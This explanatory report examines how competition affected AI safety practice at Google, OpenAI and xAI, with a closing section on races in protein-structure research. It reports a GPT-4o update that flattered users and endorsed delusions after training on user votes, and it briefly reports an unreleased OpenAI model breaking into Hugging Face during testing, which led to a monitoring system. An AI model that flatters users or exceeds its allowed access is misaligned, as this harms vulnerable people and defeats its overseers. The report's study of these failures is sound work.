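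Brain and DeepMind had been one laboratory for almost two years by then, so their old rivalry can't have caused the delay. Pressure from other companies is a more likely cause, though Google's managers chose the release date.

Google published safety information sooner for Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described the company's approach to safety on 13 October, the day Kavukcuoglu announced that everyone could use the model. The full report is more than 90 pages long and covers outside testing for chemical, biological and cyber risks. Selected users had started to get access to Argon two weeks earlier, but they were a much smaller group than those who got Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

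### Limits on publication

Google had begun to restrict its researchers' papers before the merger. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world — until ChatGPT caught up* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2023) reports that Dean told staff in February 2023 that they would share their work only after Google had turned it into products. The timing suggests that ChatGPT, rather than the merger, prompted the change.

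The restrictions later tightened. *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* (Heikkilä and Morris, 2025), based on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind researchers, describes a stricter review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper today. Researchers also said that DeepMind was reluctant to publish results that made Gemini look worse than its competitors, and one said it had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like a hostile act. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws. DeepMind said it publishes hundreds of papers a year.

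Holding back a better training method for six months doesn't make anyone less safe, and may even slow the race with other companies a little, but delaying a paper on a flaw in a chatbot can make users less safe. Researchers often give a developer time to repair a flaw before they publish it, and that delay should end when the repair is done. If a company waits because publication would embarrass it or annoy a competitor, users may keep relying on a faulty model, with no set date for learning about the flaw.

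The limits also bias any comparison of Google before and after the merger. The Transformer became famous because Google published it and other companies built on it. If the merged laboratory had an idea of similar importance in 2025, Google may be using it in Gemini without outsiders knowing.

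## OpenAI's GPT-4o update and the testers who were overruled

Arena's visitors rank models by voting for the answers they prefer, and OpenAI collects similar votes from ChatGPT users. In April 2025 the company gave such feedback more influence over GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them when it should have objected, a fault AI researchers call sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's testers had sensed a problem, but the company launched the update anyway and withdrew it within days.

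### The training and the launch

OpenAI's first report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison called that account "relatively thin". OpenAI's second report, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came out on 2 May and explained the training and the decision to launch.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed the chatbot's memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

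A simplified calculation shows how that can happen. Let f be the amount of flattery. Suppose users reward flattery in proportion, while the primary signal penalises it more and more steeply. If the users' votes have a weight of w, training pushes the model to maximise

w·f − (1 − w)·f²/2,

which is highest when f = w/(1 − w). Raising w from 10% to 30% takes flattery from 0.11 to 0.43. The weight triples but flattery nearly quadruples, because the votes gain influence and the penalty loses it. These weights are invented, since OpenAI didn't give the real ones.

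The new version then went through OpenAI's usual checks. It did well on offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of questions. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested whether a malicious user could get harmful help. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Experienced model designers also talked to it, in what staff call a "vibe check", and some said it felt slightly off.

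None of the checks OpenAI required before release tested for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to flatter users. Some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research had not yet become part of the release process.

OpenAI had to decide whether its testers' subjective impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good results. It chose to launch, which it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the model's flattery by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every conversation. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

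### How HH won

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, later described a contest between candidate versions of the update. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and some anonymously. Engineers had built many versions and kept the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers from one of these, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

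In early 2023, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, introduced systematic measurement of how often people used it. Turley said this was controversial because researchers cared whether a demonstration was impressive and didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important metric.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, called Model Behavior, ran the vibe check. A member of the team told the Times that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI, however, said in its report that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem on Slack but didn't record it as a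 test result. But if the unnamed employees are right, OpenAI made the warning sound vaguer than it was, which the Slack messages would confirm or disprove.

The offline tests didn't penalise flattery and the A/B test rewarded it, so testing more candidates made a flattering winner more likely. The Model Behavior team objected only after HH had won, and its review set no minimum standard that HH had to meet. The testers couldn't say how many people the new tone would harm, so they had no figure to set against the measured gain that HH's supporters could cite.

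A small A/B test is also much better at detecting a popular change than a rare harm. If 10,000 users each compared the new version with the old one and 52% preferred the new one, that lead would be four standard errors, far too large to be luck. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the new version raised that share by half, the test group would contain 10 or 11 such people instead of 7, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week that spring, the same increase would affect 175,000. OpenAI would have missed even a large increase, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

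Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks. That is fair in hindsight, but a company can't cancel a release whenever a tester dislikes its tone. Executives would need to know how often such objections had proved right, and OpenAI gave no figures. They could also have taken the less drastic step of delaying the release while somebody wrote a test for the suspected fault. Anthropic had developed such a test for sycophancy in 2022.

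Overruling the vibe check was a safety shortcut if the check was a safeguard, but OpenAI's process at the time treated it as advice. The check was meant to catch problems that didn't show up in the numbers, and OpenAI overruled it because users liked the new version. OpenAI didn't skip a required sycophancy test, because it had none.

### What happened to users

OpenAI acknowledged that the update validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected examples that users had reported. In one, a user told ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied that it was proud of them for speaking the truth.

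The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't all be attributed to HH, because it was the default for only about four days. TechYes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong* noted that some families' accounts of delusions predated HH. One of the three who died was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March.

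Withdrawing HH didn't end the problem, because OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. This decision is harder to defend than the launch of HH, since by then the company knew what was wrong.

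Other evidence is about ChatGPT in general. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but this may be because lonely or distressed people use chatbots more. OpenAI's figure of 0.07%, equivalent to 560,000 people, came from conversations after August 2025. It includes people with possible symptoms who would have been ill anyway.

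In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o to maximise engagement, and quotes the company's admission that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states present sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to make them dependent.

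OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The coordinated cases were still at an early stage in August 2026, when the judge approved the plaintiffs' team of lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In a separate case over a murder-suicide, a federal judge allowed two parallel suits to continue but didn't rule on what caused the deaths.

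The evidence shows that the update made ChatGPT more sycophantic and that some people had crises while using GPT-4o, but not how many of those crises the model caused or how many people HH harmed.

### The new release rules

In its second report, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to vibe checks, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch. OpenAI had expected the April update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance. It promised to announce small updates in future and explain their known limitations.

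OpenAI did later test for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported a score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, so by Goodhart's law, a better score on a similar test is weaker evidence than it looks. The A/B results are more convincing because they come from real conversations, although they still depend on OpenAI's own definition of sycophancy.

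Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford had also judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. In October 2025 OpenAI updated the model again with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) said the update had led to 65–80% fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards.

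Many users missed GPT-4o. After complaints that GPT-5 was cold, Altman restored the older model for paying subscribers, and it remained available until February 2026. Silberling (2026) noted in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. By then, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose it each day, according to Fortune (2026).

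It's less clear whether the industry has improved. A Stanford study covered in TechInsider's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* found that nearly half of language models' known weaknesses disappear, on average 16 months after a paper first describes them, but that the tendency to agree with users had grown. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) described research in which chatbots gave up a correct answer after a user pushed back for a few turns. One of the universities involved said companies had made substantial changes since that research.

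A lower sycophancy score also doesn't show whether a tester's objection can now stop a launch. That December, OpenAI's executives overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. The article didn't mention a safety objection, so it doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise.

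### A measurement error, or competition?

One could read the episode as a measurement error. OpenAI wanted to know whether answers were useful but measured whether people liked them, and it had no test to distinguish the two. Georgetown Law notes that sycophancy was common across the industry before April 2025. In a 2023 Anthropic study, models trained to predict human preferences often scored well-written sycophantic answers above correct ones. A company with no rivals would still want satisfied customers and could make the same mistake. The launch also did not benefit OpenAI, because its most vocal users hated HH.

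Unnamed people who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that some staff had warned earlier that relying too heavily on user feedback could make the model unsafe. They said OpenAI already trained it on users' choices between side-by-side responses, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices barely improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on Arena, which OpenAI watched closely. Good scores with users brought visible success, as dashboards showed staff how much GPT-4o was adding to the number of daily users, and managers celebrated the figures at company meetings. These accounts explain how the flattery got into the model better than they explain the launch.

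The best evidence of pressure from other companies dates from after the update. In October 2025 Turley declared a "code orange", according to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. He wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and he linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In his "code red" memo in December, Altman called for "better use of user signals" and said that OpenAI should be at the top of Arena. OpenAI's spokespeople responded that the company aims for "healthy engagement", that returning users show ChatGPT is useful, and that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

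None of this shows that a rival's release set the date of the April launch. Competition between companies also can't explain why OpenAI had no sycophancy test, since Anthropic faced the same competition and had one. OpenAI could have added a test or given the Model Behavior team a veto without any other company's agreement. Competition matters more to what happened after OpenAI made ChatGPT less flattering. Some users complained and managers worried about growth, so a company that makes its chatbot less flattering may lose customers to one that doesn't. That gives OpenAI a reason to allow more flattery again, even though it can now measure it.

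## Safety research, testing time and release dates at OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI had no test for flattery when it launched the GPT-4o update of April 2025. It was better prepared for catastrophic risks, with a research team, a set of tests and a written policy on when to use them. But safety research needs chips that product teams also want, and safety tests take time before a launch, which product teams want to be early.

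### The Superalignment team's compute

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which would work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led it. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a four-year deadline and promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date". The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute.

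Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it had never received anything close to 20%. The team was allocated compute through the same quarterly budget process as everyone else. Between the quarterly meetings, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects, but the sources said executives routinely rejected the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn's questions.

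The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas. Five sources said the problem worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Altman. Altman soon returned and Sutskever stopped working at the company, which left the team without anyone influential enough to argue for its chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. On either account, the public promise did little to protect the team, which would not have needed an influential advocate if managers had treated the 20% as reserved.

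Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was moving them to other teams. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said the company had to keep improving its safety work as models became more powerful. They favoured rigorous testing of current models over theoretical work on future ones. Kahn's summary of their reply includes no figure for the team's compute.

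Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about this term, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork. Researchers who lose a contest for chips are not neutral, but these sources risked more by talking than by staying silent.

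### Why the promise was hard to check

One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. If the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, the promise could have meant any of the following:

| Interpretation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 20% in all, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
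| 20% in all, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

If the team received 2 units in its first year, it got a tenth of what OpenAI owed it under the first interpretation, two-fifths under the second and twice what it was owed under the third. OpenAI could therefore have given the team very little for years and still claimed to be on schedule.

The promise was also based on OpenAI's compute in July 2023, and the company kept adding chips. Even a generous version of the promise would soon have covered only a small share of the total. If compute started at 100 units and doubled every year, 20 units would be 20% of it in the first year but only 2.5% in the fourth.

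OpenAI also didn't make clear who should get the compute. At the start of the announcement, it promised the compute to the new team's effort, but later it promised it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said it expected many teams to contribute. The company could therefore have counted other teams' alignment work toward the total. To make the promise checkable, OpenAI would have had to state the number of chip-hours, the schedule and which projects counted, and let someone outside the research organisation see the records.

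No test or safeguard depended on the team's research at the time, so refusing it compute was not a safety shortcut. But setting resources aside is one of the few ways to protect work that scores badly in a contest, and it fails if nobody can measure how much has been set aside.

By August 2026 OpenAI was using a similar percentage of compute for a different kind of safety work. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a monitoring system that checks a model's internal activity at every token and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of anything worrying. It adds roughly 20% to the compute a training run needs, so monitoring takes about a sixth of the total. OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning on its most capable models. No team has to bid for this compute every quarter, and the percentage is clearly defined because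 it is measured against the training run itself.

OpenAI made the system mandatory only after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The company had not been monitoring that model because, according to Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring may catch such behaviour sooner, but it doesn't replace the research on prevention that Superalignment was supposed to do.

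### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was the first big opportunity to apply it. According to a Washington Post article that the Sun Journal republished, OpenAI's leaders set the launch date and testers compressed the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. Three people said that members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party.

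A representative of the Preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough for the tests, although he admitted that the timing was "squeezed". His team had held practice runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, Murati and other executives had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. Spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

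The earlier version was a useful safeguard because it let executives keep their launch date without ignoring a bad result, but it could help only with hazards that testers found within the week. The team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews the results and advises the leadership, that it would have limited time to analyse them. If OpenAI cut that review short to keep the launch date, it took a safety shortcut, even if every test ran to completion. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and the Post reported no dangerous ability that the tests had missed, but a release process also has to work when a model is unsafe. The team's own conclusion was "Let's not do it again," according to the representative.

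### From months to days

By April 2025, short safety tests appeared to have become normal at OpenAI. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) added that the newspaper had spoken to eight people and that the tests were also less thorough and had fewer resources. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes got less than a week for newer models. Some researchers said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as models helping with biological weapons.

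Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) argued that the company could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it had built a growing set of automated evaluations so its testing could keep up. According to the full text, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company runs these evaluations on every covered model before release. Each one has a preset threshold that indicates a possibly dangerous ability. If the model stays below the thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to make the model misbehave.

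The argument for automation is convincing where a test has a fixed set of questions, because a company can put 10,000 questions to many copies of a model at once and get a month's worth of answers in a day. A small update to a familiar model also needs less testing than a new model does. GPT-4 was new in 2023, so comparing its six months of testing with a few days for a later update exaggerates the decline in testing time.

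Looking for unexpected faults takes longer. Suppose a team of testers comes across a particular hazard once in every 30 days of work, on average. Its chance of finding the hazard within t days is

1 − e^(−t/30).

That is 15% in 5 days, 63% in 30 days and 99.8% in six months. Six such teams working separately could find as much in 5 days as one does in 30. OpenAI could therefore make up for lost time by adding testers, but the Financial Times' sources said the company had cut resources as well as time.

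Automated tests also miss any fault that their questions don't cover, however often a company runs them. The deep dives are supposed to check whether the tests still measure the right things, but they take longer, so they're most at risk when managers want a launch within days.

Some of the cut in testing time from months to days may have come from automation, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI took safety shortcuts. The allegation about biological weapons is more serious because OpenAI's own policy covered that risk. If the company stopped testing for it properly to release models sooner, it took a shortcut.

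### Outside testers

Companies also invite independent organisations to examine models before release. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some of these testers now got days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on each tester's use. These organisations can't make up for a short deadline by adding people, because everyone would be waiting for the same connection.

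Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that companies give testers access to their models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He thought this explained the short deadlines and limited access. A tester who refuses an unreasonable deadline may not get access to the next model.

Cost is also a problem. The head of EquiStamp, a testing company, said a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, built around serious, unpublished software flaws. Buying one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company dismissed the concern, telling him its model could find new flaws on the open internet. That might well be true, but letting a model search for flaws in other people's working systems as part of a test could itself do harm.

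The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was still testing the models, so more days before launch wouldn't have prevented it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims can cause harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, outsiders need access much earlier, when the model is unfinished and the developer has even less reason to share it.

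### The "code red" and GPT-5.2

Altman sent his "code red" memo on 1 December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had topped several leaderboards. He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He moved staff and compute to the chatbot and postponed work on advertising, shopping and AI agents. He also wrote that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week and that it had beaten Gemini 3 in the company's internal evaluations, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025).

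OpenAI had done this before. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), Chen described code reds as a way to focus the company on one topic. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford reported in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (2025) that earlier ones had responded to DeepSeek and to Anthropic's Claude. The December one was to last eight weeks. An employee who worked on ChatGPT told the reporters that the company had been getting distracted and that the change was good for the team. A code red effectively suspends the usual internal contest for resources and lets the chief executive decide which project gets them. This can end a lot of wasteful argument, but it also takes resources from other projects without any assessment of whether they deserved them.

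The promised model was GPT-5.2. TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert* cites a report by The Verge that OpenAI had moved the release up from later in December to December 9. The model came out on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1. The employees whom executives overruled had wanted more time to improve the model, and the Wall Street Journal reported no safety objection. The dispute is therefore evidence that competition affected the release date at the expense of quality, but not that OpenAI skipped or shortened a safety test.

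Executives denied that Gemini 3 had set the date. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the company had worked on GPT-5.2 for many months. She said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Selected business customers had been trying the model for several weeks, so some version must have existed before the memo. These accounts don't contradict The Verge's report, because a company can spend months on a model and still launch it a week or two early.

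Simo also denied that OpenAI had rushed the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). She said GPT-5.2 was safer than earlier models on nearly every measure, including its handling of self-harm and emotional reliance, and that OpenAI released models only when it was confident that staff had followed the safety protocols. The customers' trials are weak support for this, because companies such as Box and Zoom were checking whether the model was useful in their products. The dates on which OpenAI began and finished safety tests on the final version would be much better evidence.

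OpenAI delayed at least one product despite competitive pressure, even during a code red. It had planned to introduce an "adult mode" for ChatGPT in December, but Simo said it would come in the first quarter of 2026 because the company was still working on how to identify teenagers without misidentifying adults.

In OpenAI's published comparisons, GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts on 70.9% of tasks in GDPval, the company's own benchmark of professional work, against 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 38.8% for GPT-5. Altman said Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's internal figures less than he had feared, according to Storyboard18. But by August 2026 he admitted that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be, particularly in pretraining, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026). In December, Kahn and colleagues had already mentioned rumours that several large pretraining runs had produced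 no improvement. A sprint of a few weeks can finish a model that is nearly ready but can do little about a problem in pretraining.

### What OpenAI may do if a rival is less careful

Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in a given area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. High capability makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while Critical capability could create new ones. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it would kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

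To make an adjustment under the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the release has happened, judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it.

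There is a reasonable argument for weakening safeguards when a rival's model lacks them. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from that model, they have little need to break through the safeguards on an equally capable one. Strict safeguards at OpenAI would then inconvenience honest users without preventing many attacks. But this argument holds only if the rival's model is at least as useful to attackers. If OpenAI's model is better, weakening its safeguards would give attackers help they couldn't get from the rival's.

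The argument is much weaker for accidents. The risk that a rival's model might escape its developer's control doesn't make an escape from OpenAI less likely or less harmful. If two companies each run an independent 2% risk of a severe accident, the risk of at least one accident is almost 4%. The framework doesn't limit the clause to misuse by outsiders, so OpenAI would have to distinguish accidents from misuse when it judged the overall risk.

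The clause could also spread one company's low standards to others. Suppose companies A and B both have such a clause and their safeguards score 80 on some scale, while C releases a comparable model whose safeguards score 30. A and B may each drop to 31. If C then drops to 10, they may drop to 11. A and B would still be more careful than C, as the clause requires, but their standards would depend on C's. The condition on overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI's own leadership decides whether the company has met it.

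Under a less conspicuous passage that may matter more in practice, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' releases when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The passage does not separately require OpenAI to announce that a competitor's conduct affected the decision, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence an ordinary release without OpenAI invoking the clause.

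In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building.

### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. A competitor that wanted to use a clause like OpenAI's would have struggled to confirm whether the model had dangerous capabilities or what safeguards it had.

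TechCrunch reported that month that researchers at rival companies had criticised the release. Boaz Barak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of a safety report reckless, but conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases. Both critics worked for competitors, but anyone could confirm that xAI had published no safety report. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results.

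xAI's model card for Grok 4 is dated 20 August, 42 days after the release. Google had taken 22 days over its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. As in Google's case, the delay doesn't show that xAI skipped its tests, but it was a safety shortcut if xAI put off the card to release the model sooner.

Business Insider reported in July 2025 that contractors working on xAI's Grok through a Scale AI platform had instructions to help the model beat Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on WebDev Arena, a leaderboard for building web pages. Arena's chief executive told the publication that collecting data to improve a model in this way was a normal part of training. This is a fair defence, since better web pages are useful to customers. The instructions show that xAI wanted to win a particular ranking, but not that it took people or time away from safety work to do so.

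In February 2026, one former xAI employee told The Verge that "safety is a dead org at xAI", and another said that Musk wanted a less restrained model because he regarded safety as a form of censorship. Both spoke anonymously during a wave of departures, and their accounts don't show which tests xAI ran on any particular model. Musk replied on X that safety was everyone's job at the company rather than the job of a separate department.

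Musk's arrangement avoids the danger of setting up a safety team and then ignoring it. But it gives every engineer both a visible score to raise and safety checks that few people will notice, and Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect the checks to suffer as a result. It also makes it nobody's main job to ask for more compute or a later release date. OpenAI often refused such requests from its safety staff, but because the staff made them, outsiders could learn what the company had refused.

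## What competition did to speed and quality in other fields

In other fields, researchers have compared people doing similar work under more and less competitive pressure, sometimes by setting the pressure themselves. A case like the launch of GPT-4o can't show how much more careful OpenAI would have been without competitors, because there is no similar launch without them to compare it with.

### Racing to publish protein structures

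Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first laboratory to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied the effects of coming second. Projects that came second were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal, and their papers received 21% fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school's magazine.

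Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, asked whether the fear of losing also makes the work worse. In their model, a scientist decides how long to work on a project, m. Quality, Q(m), rises with time, but more and more slowly. The scientist chooses the m that maximises

e^(−rm)·P·Q(m)·[πθ₁ + (1 − π)θ₂],

where P is the project's potential, r is the rate at which delay reduces the reward, π is the chance of finishing first, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the credit for first and second place. More time improves the work but lowers π.

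For example, let Q(m) be 1 − e^(−m/6), with m in months, let r be 1% a month, and let second place be worth 80% of first. A scientist without rivals would work for about 17 months and achieve 94% of the project's potential. If there were a 90% chance that a rival was working on the same protein and had started within six months of the first scientist, both would stop after about 12 months, at 86%. If second place were worth nothing, they would stop after less than 5 months, at 53%.

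A project's potential doesn't affect this choice directly, but promising projects attract more rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important projects the most.

To test this, Hill and Stein needed a measure of quality that didn't depend on how interesting a protein was. They found one in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures. Most teams that contribute to it grow crystals of a protein, fire X-rays through them, and fit a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. They can stop improving the crystals or the model whenever they think the result is good enough. Hill and Stein combined three measures of that result into one index:

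- Resolution is the smallest distance that the X-ray data can distinguish. Scientists give it in ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre, and a smaller number is better.
- R-free measures how badly the model fits the roughly 10% of the data that the team set aside and didn't use to build it.
- Ramachandran outliers are places where the protein's backbone bends at an implausible angle, usually because the model is wrong.

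The archive calculates or checks all of these itself, so a team can't inflate them. Hill and Stein estimated each structure's potential by predicting how often other papers would cite it, using only facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as the species and the number of earlier papers on the protein.

Hill and Stein then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. Among 16,215 structures from ordinary university and industry laboratories, the high-potential ones were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race, up from about 6%. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, but their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. Careless scientists' preference for famous problems can't explain most of the quality gap, because among structures from the same laboratory head, the high-potential ones were still about half a standard deviation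 worse.

### Scientists with less reason to race

Promising proteins might also be harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size, a good predictor of difficulty, reduced the estimated effect on quality by only about a tenth. But size isn't the only thing that makes a protein difficult, so Hill and Stein also looked for scientists who solved similar proteins but had little interest in being first.

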